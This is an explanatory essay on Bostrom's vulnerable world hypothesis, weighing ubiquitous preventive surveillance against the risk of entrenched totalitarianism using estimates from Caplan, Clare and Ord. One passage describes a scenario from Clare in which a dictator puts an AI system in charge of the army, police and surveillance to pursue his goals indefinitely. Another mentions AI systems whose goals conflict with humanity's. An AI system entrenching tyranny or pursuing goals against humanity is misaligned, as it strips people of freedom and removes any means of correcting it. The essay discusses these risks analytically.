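# How Moral Views Change the Verdict on Ubiquitous Preventive Surveillance

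## What is ubiquitous preventive surveillance, and why has it been proposed?

Ubiquitous preventive surveillance is the real-time monitoring of everyone to intercept acts of mass destruction before they happen. Ordinary police forces, by contrast, mostly investigate crimes that have already taken place and watch people they already suspect. A single sufficiently bad failure would defeat the purpose of a preventive system. A handful of philosophers have argued that humanity may one day need such a system to survive. In the wrong hands, it could also make a tyranny very hard to overthrow, and most of the philosophical interest lies in how to weigh that danger against the danger of mass destruction.

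Nick Bostrom makes the fullest case for ubiquitous preventive surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that many earlier authors discussed the underlying worry, though he knows of no in-depth analysis before Bostrom's.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since he sees no sign that humanity has been careful. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent a technology. If the urn contains a black ball and research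 goes on, someone will eventually draw it.

To show what a black ball might look like, he imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. In the imagined history, a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass would have been enough.

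Szilard's position is then close to hopeless. If he keeps his reasons to himself, he cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, and if he explains them, he spreads the secret. Even if he won over Einstein, and the two of them persuaded Roosevelt to have the American government shut every university physics department, the expelled doctoral students would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Foreign physicists would discover the secret independently. Governments could then try to confiscate glass, batteries and magnets, but people would hide some, and shards of glass would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time. In the version that Bostrom labels optimistic, attackers destroy many cities anyway, and the authorities resort to paid informants, police raids on homes and on-the-spot executions for possessing the wrong materials. In the pessimistic version, factions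 fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who could build a bomb.

Physics did not turn out this way, but Nielsen gives some reason not to dismiss the story. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money, yet the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost something like $50,000 as electricity, so energy was not the main expense. He also recalls an interview in which Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, said that anyone with about a dozen kilos of plutonium-oxide powder and some high explosive could find the rest of a crude bomb in a hardware store. Cities are safe largely because the material is hard to get. That does not show that a black ball exists, but it does suggest that gut feelings about how hard mass destruction has to be aren't worth much. Before 1933, most people's gut feelings would have been wrong about nuclear weapons too. Nielsen calls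 the rough converse of Bostrom's idea the "Friendly World Hypothesis", and admits that he took it for granted for most of his life but no longer does.

### The hypothesis itself

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are. Bostrom calls the present state of affairs the "semi-anarchic default condition", and he defines it by three features:

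1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose the act.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
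3. Motives are diverse. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few people would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. Bostrom notes that this is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu as a share of population, and that the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. An event at either threshold would be the worst in recorded history, but it would leave billions of people alive to rebuild.

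He chose that threshold deliberately, because he is asking whether staying in the semi-anarchic condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. He thinks that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. He mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis, on which the default result is an existential catastrophe, but sets it aside. Evidence that some future technology could kill two billion people supports the hypothesis as he states it, but leaves open whether any technology could kill everyone. Someone who favours surveillance mainly to prevent extinction needs the stronger version, which is less likely to be true.

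### Why deterrence fails

Surveillance of individuals addresses only some of the dangers that Bostrom describes. It is most useful where destruction becomes easy enough for individuals or small groups, as in the story of the easy bomb. It does little good when two nuclear powers each gain by striking first, and it might even do harm, since the bloodiest wars in history depended on states with firm control over their own populations. For that kind of danger, Bostrom's remedy is global governance.

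How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens civilization depends on how much damage one successful attack does. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotonnes. Most cities in that world would probably survive. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single point of release, one successful group would be enough, and he expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years.

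Bostrom fears what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Punishment deters people by making the consequences of a crime outweigh its benefits to them, which doesn't work on someone who is ready to die or wants everyone else to die. Bostrom lists ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, delusion and curiosity about what would happen among the motives. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. Even certain capture would not help much, because the police would catch the culprit only after a city had been destroyed.

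Bostrom thinks that shrinking the group of would-be destroyers instead would reduce the risk surprisingly little. Nobody knows how destructive a black-ball technology would be, so nobody knows how many attackers it would take to bring civilization down. It might be one, or it might be thousands. He suggests spreading one's uncertainty evenly over orders of magnitude, so that "between 1 and 10" is as likely as "between 100 and 1,000". Halving the number of would-be destroyers then makes a difference only if the number required falls between the old figure and half of it, an interval of about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty covers three orders, halving the group removes about 10 per cent of the risk, and if it covers six, about 5 per cent. These figures match Bostrom's range of 5 to 10 per cent.

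Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the residual is not a fixed list of people, because totalitarianism drives people into it to a significant extent. The effect is named after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites an alien invasion. A novel is weak evidence for a claim about real terrorists, and although Ćirković also cites scholars who have written on the morbid side of totalitarian ideology, he does not measure how large the effect is. Still, if he is right, a surveillance system that became oppressive could create the kind of people it was built to catch.

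Bostrom considers several alternatives to monitoring. He thinks that stopping technological progress altogether is barely feasible and would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy fails because others rediscover the secret, and controlling materials works for plutonium but not for something as common as glass. He recommends narrower safeguards, especially in biotechnology, but regards them as partial. For the general case, he sees no substitute for a state that can detect an attack in preparation and stop it.

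### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates the idea with a hypothetical system called the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could observe any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and software interprets the stream in real time, classifying the wearer's activity, hand movements and nearby objects.

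If the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", one of several vast office complexes staffed day and night. There a "freedom officer" watches the video on several screens and listens through headphones. The officer can speak to the wearer over an audio link to ask for an explanation or a better view, and can also send an inspector, a police rapid-response unit or a drone. In the small fraction of cases where the wearer carries on after repeated warnings, the police may arrest him or the state may impose some other penalty. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them adequately, which includes most indoor spaces and motor vehicles.

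The sketch has privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and the system can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Automated checks and human overseers monitor the officers. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian vocabulary deliberately, to remind readers of the full range of ways such a system could be used.

Bostrom says that if the price of monitoring one person for a year fell to around US$140, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. People often mistake this for an estimate of what the Panopticon would cost today. He adds that the system would then plausibly pay for itself, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. All of this assumes that the system works as intended. Bostrom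 gives no figures for how often the software would miss a plot or flag an innocent person. This is a serious omission because his own standard is interception "with extremely high reliability".

Bostrom argues that waiting until a black ball appears could leave too little time to respond. A laboratory might publish a result, and a blogger might then work out how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. Governments would have days or perhaps hours to act, whereas the surveillance system would take many years to build. He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He grants that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", since someone would only need to switch the system on. But he also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny if it prevented a cruder one launched in a panic.

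### What Bostrom claims

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against a wide range of vulnerabilities. Bostrom calls this a considerable reason in their favour, one whose strength is "roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true". For illustration, someone who thinks the hypothesis 5 per cent likely should give this reason a tenth of the weight that it has for someone who thinks it 50 per cent likely. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. His claim is narrower than the advocacy of mass surveillance that people often took it for. One example is *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell of a talk he gave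 in Vancouver.

He also says that he will discuss almost none of the potential downsides, partly because people already know them well, and he warns readers not to infer that the objections are weak. He does mention that despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, that an intolerant majority could impose itself on every part of life, and that people who felt permanently on the record might grow bland and guarded. He declines to judge the overall balance, going no further than to say that even if surveillance raised the risk of totalitarianism on net, "it might be worth accepting that risk".

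Some of Bostrom's critics concede the point. One of them wrote *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and accepted in the discussion of it that Bostrom argues "pro-tanto" (he offers one reason among others) and does not claim to settle the matter. The critic took the Panopticon to be mostly a rhetorical device for showing what very large stakes might justify, but still thought the narrower claim false.

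If a reason's strength is proportional to a probability, it also depends on how bad the prevented disaster would be. The paper leaves readers to judge how bad that is, and moral views disagree about it sharply.

### Other proposals

The philosopher Mark Walker proposed watching everyone before Bostrom did. In *Human Extinction and Farsighted Universal Surveillance* (2012), he considered spreading microscopic sensors everywhere to defend against threats from genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He recognised that the sensors would erode privacy on a previously unimaginable scale, but he argued that many details of a person's private life have no bearing on security, so engineers might design the system to mask them. He conjectured, plausibly, that masking would even help security because the public would more readily accept the sensors.

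In the same year, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu's *Unfit for the Future* (2012) argued that people's moral psychology lags behind their power. People can now affect the whole world and the distant future, but their motives evolved for cooperation in small groups. The book's main remedy is moral enhancement, the deliberate improvement of people's moral motivation, including by biomedical means. BioEdge's *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?* quotes the two doubting that liberal democracy will avert catastrophe. Some readers also credit them with a case for "massive surveillance". Their clearest contribution to that case is in *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, a reply to a critic. There they deny that people have a moral right to privacy, which would be an obstacle to such surveillance, though they allow that the law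 may have good grounds for granting a legal right.

Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, gives the bluntest version in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), a blog post about the strongest argument against libertarianism. If humanity lasts another million years at eight billion people, with lives of eighty years, then 100 trillion people are still to come, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected loss of 100 million lives. Huemer adds that technology keeps becoming more potent and more efficient, and that people can nearly always use it for bad ends. If those trends continue far enough, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply. Among eight billion people somebody will want to, and Huemer predicts that the species would then last about a day.

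Huemer doubts the obvious alternatives. Tightly controlling dangerous technologies requires knowing in advance which ones they are, and defence usually costs more than attack. That leaves closely monitoring everyone at all times, "especially" government officials. He is not arguing for concentration camps or censorship, and says he chose the title to attract clicks. He ends by asking readers for a better option. When one suggested that a civilization spread over many planets would be hard to destroy, Huemer agreed but said that world-destroying technology seems likely to arrive much sooner than settlements on other planets.

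Huemer and Bostrom reach the same conclusion, but Huemer's argument concerns extinction and relies on the value of people who do not yet exist. Anyone who gives those future lives little weight will find the argument much weaker, but may still be moved by Bostrom's concern about more than a billion deaths among people now alive.

### Three futures, four ways of judging them

Weighing these proposals means comparing three futures. In the first, an ordinary long future, humanity survives for a very long time under governments that come and go. In the second, humanity goes extinct. The third is entrenched totalitarianism, in which a state has total control over all or most of humanity for millennia or for ever. Past tyrannies fell to invasion, revolt or quarrels over the succession, and the fear is that a worldwide state with perfect surveillance would face none of these. Bostrom similarly argues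 that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, the regime might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls such an outcome an "unrecoverable dystopia", and describes it as "enforced" when a small group wants that world and imposes it on everyone else.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction meets the first condition and entrenched totalitarianism the second, so surveillance may trade one existential risk for another. The definition is also less neutral than it sounds. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticizes it for setting the bar needlessly high, because it excludes disasters that cause mass suffering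 but that humanity survives. Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2024) objects that the dominant approach to the subject defines existential risk by the loss of large quantities of value, based on utilitarian assumptions that most people do not share.

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on a scale vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Extinction is not an s-risk, because nobody would be left to suffer. Entrenched totalitarianism could be one, depending on how many people lived under it, for how long, and how badly the regime treated them.

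Suppose, using invented numbers, that surveillance cuts the chance of extinction from 5 to 4 per cent and raises the chance of entrenched totalitarianism from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The first change, *a*, is one percentage point and the second, *b*, is a tenth of a point, so *a* is ten times *b*. If the two disasters are mutually exclusive, total existential risk falls from 5.1 to 4.2 per cent, which makes surveillance look well worthwhile. But judging surveillance by this total assumes that endless tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction, which is the assumption in dispute.

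Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, counting everyone who will ever live. Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. On rights-based views, people have claims that others may not override just because those others would gain more by doing so. Risk-averse views, which the philosopher Lara Buchak has formalized mathematically, let a chooser give worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would.

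## How likely are the catastrophe it would prevent and the tyranny it might entrench?

Under all of these views except the strictest rights-based ones, judging surveillance requires some idea of how much it would change the two risks. The worked example stipulates these changes, and real estimates are scarce. A few people have published a probability for a lasting worldwide tyranny. Bostrom gives no probability for extinction caused by individuals, the risk that surveillance would reduce, so one has to infer it from estimates of broader risks.

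### Why tyrannies have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan estimates that governments such as those of Russia, Germany and China killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century (*The totalitarian threat*, 2008, a chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's volume on global catastrophic risks). He argues that only a small fraction of the brutality helped these governments keep power, and that its main purpose was to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. If that is right, a government could watch everybody without being totalitarian, because surveillance provides the means of total control but not the desire for it. We therefore need to estimate the chance that a person or party with such aims gets hold of the system and never loses it.

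So far, no one has held on to totalitarian power. Caplan reviewed the record in a 2005 post for the economics website Econlib, while he was writing the chapter. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years. Caplan asks whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. If they were short-lived by nature, totalitarianism hardly counts as a global catastrophic risk. But if luck ended them, later tyrants could learn from their mistakes and rule indefinitely.

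In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, first published by 80,000 Hours in 2024, Stephen Clare attributes the collapse of past regimes to outside enemies, internal resistance and the difficulty of succession, usually in some combination. Surveillance would weaken each of these to a different degree.

Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. Watching one's own citizens does little to stop an invasion, so a regime whose surveillance system was confined to one country would remain nearly as vulnerable to foreign armies. But whoever controlled a worldwide system could follow the technological progress of every potential rival and strike before any of them became dangerous. Clare adds that a state with much more advanced AI than its competitors might conquer them, or might only need to threaten them.

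Surveillance does the most damage to internal resistance. People who want to overthrow a government have to find one another and plan in secret, and a system built to detect people preparing a bomb would also detect people preparing an uprising. Clare expects better lie detection to help dictators identify conspirators. He also points out that military leaders have sometimes refused orders they thought tyrannical, a safeguard that autonomous weapons would remove. But he allows that new technology could help resistance movements share information.

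How much this matters depends on how much dictators had to fear from revolt. The economist Ludwig von Mises thought that a dictator who defied public opinion would fall, so dictatorships and democracies facing the same public would end up with the same policies. Caplan (2007), in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, replies that Mises seriously overestimated the power of revolution to discipline dictators. If revolt was always a weak check, a system that abolished it would add less to the danger than opponents of surveillance tend to assume, and most of the danger would have to come through the other two routes.

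Caplan worries most about succession. Regimes often soften or collapse after a particularly oppressive leader dies or steps down, and the Soviet Union fell apart a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev took over. Caplan argues that a totalitarian state that wants to last must pass power to people who still believe in it. But as long as freer countries exist, it must also expose its future leaders to them or fall dangerously behind, and the exposure erodes their belief. North Korea's Kim family has managed this problem for more than 75 years, but the country is poor and isolated and has fallen behind.

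A world government would escape the dilemma, because there would be no freer countries to learn from or lose to. Surveillance might also let a ruler vet possible heirs more thoroughly than any secret police could. Clare thinks that AI might remove the need for an heir. A dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army, the police and the surveillance network, with orders to keep pursuing his goals after his death. Copies of the system and error-correcting software would stop the goals from drifting. This assumes that the dictator can specify his goals precisely enough and that the system will stick to them for centuries, and nobody knows how to guarantee either. The technical challenges are among Clare's reasons for thinking that an attempt would probably fail.

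The strength of the argument from history therefore depends on the kind of surveillance. Ubiquitous monitoring in one country with free neighbours removes one check, possibly a weak one, whereas monitoring under a single authority could remove all three.

### Caplan's 5 per cent

Caplan puts a 5 per cent probability on a world totalitarian government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand years, though he admits that this involves guesswork. He also gives the probabilities he would adopt if he learned certain facts about the future. The last column below converts each probability to a rate per century, assuming for simplicity that the danger stays constant over the next thousand years.

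| If Caplan learned that... | Chance within 1,000 years | Equivalent chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing further) | 5% | 0.5% |
| genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and people keep their reproductive freedom | 3% | 0.3% |
| the same screening arrives under extensive government regulation | 10% | 1% |
| the number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| the number of countries falls to one | 25% | 2.8% |

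The screening figures fit his concern with succession, since a government that controlled the technology could presumably select for obedience. But the number of countries matters far more, since the chance is 250 times as high with one country as with as many as now. If surveillance requires a world government, these figures seem to count strongly against it.

Caplan's 0.1 per cent is low almost by definition, because a world totalitarian government could hardly exist if the number of independent countries stayed the same. His 25 per cent covers every way the number could fall to one, including conquest by a totalitarian state as well as a peaceful merger of democracies that keep their courts and elections. Somebody deciding whether to found a world government needs to know how often the peaceful kind becomes totalitarian. Caplan doesn't estimate this, but the answer is probably below 25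 per cent.

Caplan nevertheless argues, in the chapter and again in an Econlib post (2008), that few of the problems totalitarians set out to solve were as intolerable as they seemed at the time. He says that countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century frequently grew rich, while countries that waged total war on it frequently starved. He fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday will become the excuse for a world government that turns out to be the real catastrophe. His examples are selective, since plenty of governments fought poverty without starving anybody, but the worry applies directly to ubiquitous preventive surveillance, which is a drastic remedy for a disaster that has not happened. He doesn't seem alarmed by his own 5 per cent estimate, since he says in the same post that he has never lost a night's sleep over it and that anyone frightened by the chapter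 is taking him too seriously.

### From 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 330

Clare's estimate covers a shorter period, roughly the next century, and has three steps. A totalitarian regime must emerge, come to dominate all or a large part of the world, and then entrench itself indefinitely. He expects the first step to happen. About half of the world's countries are autocracies, according to V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, and the world is slightly less democratic than it was twenty years ago. Domination is harder. The Mongols ruled about 30 per cent of the world's people and the British Empire about 25 per cent, and nobody has come close to ruling everyone. As for entrenchment, no oppressive regime has lasted unchanged for much more than a century.

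The original version of the article estimated a 10 per cent chance that somebody invents an AI system that gives a decisive edge over rivals, a 3 per cent chance that the inventor is a totalitarian state or becomes one, and a 1 per cent chance that this state entrenches its rule for ever. Multiplying these gives a 0.003 per cent chance, or about 1 in 30,000.

80,000 Hours now estimates a 25 per cent chance that future technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group tries to use it for that purpose, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying these gives 0.3 per cent, or about 1 in 330, roughly a hundred times the original figure.

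Part of the increase has a good explanation. The old chain required a totalitarian state to get the technology first, while the new one counts attempts by any leader or group. It therefore includes other routes that Clare describes, such as a politician using AI to undermine a democracy from within, an international institution slowly drifting towards tyranny, or a dictator copying or stealing a technology that a freer country invented. The rest of the increase is a change of judgment. Neither the 1 per cent for successful entrenchment nor the 5 per cent that replaced it is based on a data set, and Clare says he is uncertain about all of the numbers.

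Critics thought the original figure far too low. Clare relied on the idea that other countries have every reason to resist a totalitarian superpower, but one critic doubted that they would. Autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as Russia, Iran and North Korea do to some extent today. If autocracies control a fifth or a quarter of the world economy and neither side can defeat the other, they might keep their share indefinitely. The critic accepted that a tyranny over all or most of humanity's future is very unlikely, but put the chance of one controlling a substantial part considerably higher, perhaps above 1 per cent.

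The critic also worried about people who would want a cruel future even after careful reflection. Fanatical ideologies forbid their followers to question them, and some value punishing unbelievers for its own sake. A fanatic with powerful AI might use it to force the world to match his beliefs. The probability of this is hard to estimate, but the possibility affects both how likely an entrenched regime is and how bad it would be.

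Today's autocracies share no ideology, and opportunistic coalitions tend to break up once the common enemy weakens, as the victors of the Second World War did. That makes a permanent bloc less likely, but a single large country could still entrench itself alone. Clare thinks this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. The estimated likelihood of entrenched tyranny therefore depends heavily on whether one counts tyranny over a fifth of humanity, which the definition used here excludes because it requires control over all or most people.

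Caplan's rate of 0.5 per cent per century and Clare's revised 0.3 per cent are close, but they are weaker evidence than two independent estimates of the same event would be. Clare had read Caplan's chapter and cites its 5 per cent. They also estimate different events, since Caplan requires a single world government and Clare accepts domination of a substantial part of the world.

### How much of the danger comes from individuals

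The best-known estimates of the catastrophe risk are Toby Ord's in *The Precipice*. Ord puts the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 30, and gives another 1 in 30 to human-made risks that nobody has yet foreseen. The second category matters here because a black ball in Bostrom's sense would probably come as a surprise. The two add up to about 6.7 per cent. Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, and his definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent collapse as well as extinction.

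Surveillance could remove only part of that 6.7 per cent, because much of the risk does not come from the lone attackers and small groups against whom Bostrom thinks surveillance would be most useful.

Monitoring might catch a careless technician who skips a safety procedure in a biology laboratory, so it would prevent some accidents, but it cannot catch an error that nobody recognizes. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatonnes, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the device would react. Both reacted, and the bomb yielded 15 megatonnes. The fallout poisoned nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Twelve years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, and physicists correctly calculated that it would not.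 A freedom officer watching either group would have seen respected scientists doing authorized work.

States are a bigger gap in the protection that surveillance offers. Bostrom cites President Kennedy's belief that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of ending in nuclear war, and a study of near misses that puts the chance of avoiding nuclear war during the Cold War below 50 per cent. He notes that other scholars think the danger was always very low. In either case, governments controlled the weapons. A state that runs a surveillance system can exempt its own weapons laboratories, which presumably account for some of the risk Ord assigns to engineered pandemics.

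Bostrom fears that stronger domestic control might worsen war between states, because modern governments rely on taxes, conscripts and propaganda to fight. A government that could also detect every deserter and every protest would find a long war easier to sustain. He acknowledges that better monitoring could instead reduce conflict by helping countries check that others are keeping to an arms treaty. But he finds it equally plausible that the net effect would be harmful as long as states lack a reliable way to settle their disputes. Surveillance technology might also weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on neither side being able to destroy all of the other's weapons at once. Bostrom notes that advances in sensors, data processing, AI and drones already threaten deterrence, especially for countries with small arsenals. A surveillance state would be developing much of that technology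 anyway.

Slow damage caused by millions of people acting for ordinary reasons, such as climate change, calls for little surveillance of this kind. Dangerous emissions take years to accumulate, a government can fine polluters afterwards, and the few who avoid fines do no great harm.

The largest single risk Ord estimates, at 1 in 10, is from AI systems whose goals conflict with humanity's. Watching everybody would be a poorly targeted way to reduce this risk while building the most advanced systems takes a large company, because inspectors in a few dozen buildings would provide most of the benefit. This would change if anyone could build powerful AI at home, because it would then resemble Bostrom's easy bomb.

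The remaining risk is deliberate destruction by individuals and small groups, and some people doubt that too. Caplan read the whole 2008 volume, including its chapters on asteroids, AI and nanotechnology, and reported that only nuclear war gave him pause. Huemer (2020) answers such sceptics with an argument about technology in general. An aeroplane needs a great deal of stored energy to cross an ocean, and on 11 September 2001 terrorists released that energy into buildings. If power to do good always comes with about as much power to do harm, sceptics who expect technology to become vastly more useful should also expect it to become vastly more dangerous. This is a fair challenge, but it leaves out defence. Gene sequencing, for example, helps people design vaccines as well as pathogens. Huemer thinks attack usually has the advantage over defence, and the probability of extinction depends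 on whether he is right about the technologies people go on to invent.

### Would it catch them?

If the danger from individuals is real, whether a system could remove it depends first on how many people it has to stop. Bostrom guesses that this group, the apocalyptic residual, includes more than one person in a million, or some 8,000 people. He reasons that human character varies so much that, for any act, however reckless or self-defeating, a small fraction of people would choose it, and that more would do so once the first attack had spread the idea. As evidence that the fraction isn't zero, he mentions that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

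That is decent evidence that such people exist, but poor evidence of how many there are. It also concerns people who would destroy a city, which is less extreme than killing everyone. Extortionists need survivors to pay them, and a terrorist with a political cause usually wants some people left to live under it. The share of people who want extinction may therefore be much smaller than one in a million, perhaps one in a billion, which would be about eight people worldwide. But more people could cause extinction than want it, because somebody who released a pathogen to punish one country might kill everyone else by mistake.

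The system must be far more reliable if the residual has 8,000 members than if it has eight. If one successful use of a weapon is enough to cause the catastrophe and each member tries once, a system that stops 99.9 per cent of attempts by eight people leaves less than a 1 per cent chance that anyone succeeds. With 8,000 people, a system that stops 99.99 per cent still leaves a better-than-even chance. To get that below 1 per cent, it could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000. Hardly any human institution is that reliable, and this one would face people trying to defeat it.

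Less destructive weapons leave more room for error, because civilization would survive the first few attacks. Bostrom's reason for thinking that halving the residual would achieve little also applies to policing. If the uncertainty about how many attackers it takes to bring civilization down covers three orders of magnitude, a system that stops 90 per cent of attacks removes about a third of the risk, and one that stops 99 per cent removes about two thirds. If it covers six orders of magnitude, the same systems remove about a sixth and a third. So a very good system might still leave most of the risk in place. Bostrom says that success would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from innocent activity. With those qualifications, he thinks that a state making full use of today's technology could deal with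 a considerable part of the problem. It would be comparatively easy to spot someone mixing explosives in a garage, but much harder to spot an attacker editing a virus in a laboratory where everybody edits viruses.

A system sensitive enough to catch nearly every plotter will also accuse innocent people. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would accuse eight million of them to find 8,000 plotters, or a thousand for each one. Bostrom imagines that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, and 800,000 innocent people would be imprisoned.

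Those prisoners have friends and relatives, which brings back Ćirković's objection that oppression creates the people the system exists to catch. By Bostrom's arithmetic, doubling the residual would add about as much risk as halving it removes, some 5 to 10 per cent, and a system that stopped nine attacks in ten would more than make up for that. The objection is stronger where a single attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, because a nearly perfect system that faces twice as many attackers is about twice as likely to let one through. The size of the effect is unknown, since nobody has measured how many would-be destroyers a surveillance state would create.

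Against the worst weapons, surveillance works only if it covers the whole world, because a pathogen released in one unwatched country can spread to all the others. Bostrom therefore compares a state that refused to monitor its citizens, even out of respect for their constitutional rights, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He adds that, as far as this argument goes, it would be satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose the necessary measures on everyone else. That would be the most direct way to achieve worldwide coverage, but it is also the concentration of power that Caplan considers the greatest political danger. A treaty under which each country watches its own people would preserve many separate countries, and so keep outside enemies as a check on tyranny, but any of the 200 or so governments might cheat.

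The features that would make a surveillance system effective at preventing extinction are largely the ones that would make it hard to overthrow. This is the main weakness of treating the two risks as separate numbers, as the worked example does.

### What the estimates support

An estimate of *a*, the cut in the probability of extinction, can start from Ord's 6.7 per cent for engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies. The shares used here are invented. If individuals and small groups account for half of that risk and surveillance would stop half of their attacks, *a* is about 1.7 percentage points over a century. If they account for a tenth and surveillance would stop a third, *a* is about 0.2 points. Tripling Ord's figures would raise the first result to 5 points, while a reader who shares Caplan's doubts would put *a* close to zero. The worked example's one point is therefore possible,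 but towards the optimistic end.

The rise in the probability of entrenched totalitarianism, *b*, is no better known. If surveillance doubled the danger that Caplan and Clare describe, *b* would be 0.3 to 0.5 points per century, three to five times the example's tenth of a point. If it came with a world government and Caplan's 25 per cent applied, *b* would be about 2.3 points. But *b* might also be close to zero, because most of the danger might exist without a deliberate system. Bostrom notes that governments' capacity to monitor their citizens is already growing quickly, with or without any plan to prevent mass destruction. *b* could even be negative if, as he also notes is possible, a careful project forestalled a more dangerous one.

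In the worked example, *a* is ten times *b*. If *a* is 1.7 points and *b* is 0.3, *a* is about six times *b*, and if they are 0.2 and 2.3, *a* is about one-twelfth of *b*. No experiment or historical record narrows this range much, because there has never been a worldwide surveillance system, a worldwide tyranny or an extinction of humanity. The published figures come from a handful of thoughtful people who mostly say they are guessing.

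## When does a total utilitarian favour it?

Even guesses this rough can settle some cases for a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being across everyone who will ever live. She needs to know how many times larger *a* is than *b*, and how bad an entrenched tyranny would be compared with how good an ordinary long future would be. She considers an ordinary long future enormously valuable, so she counts extinction as a far greater loss than most people do.

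The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the reverse. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago, so if the surviving 1 per cent rebuilt, nearly all of civilized history could still lie ahead of them.

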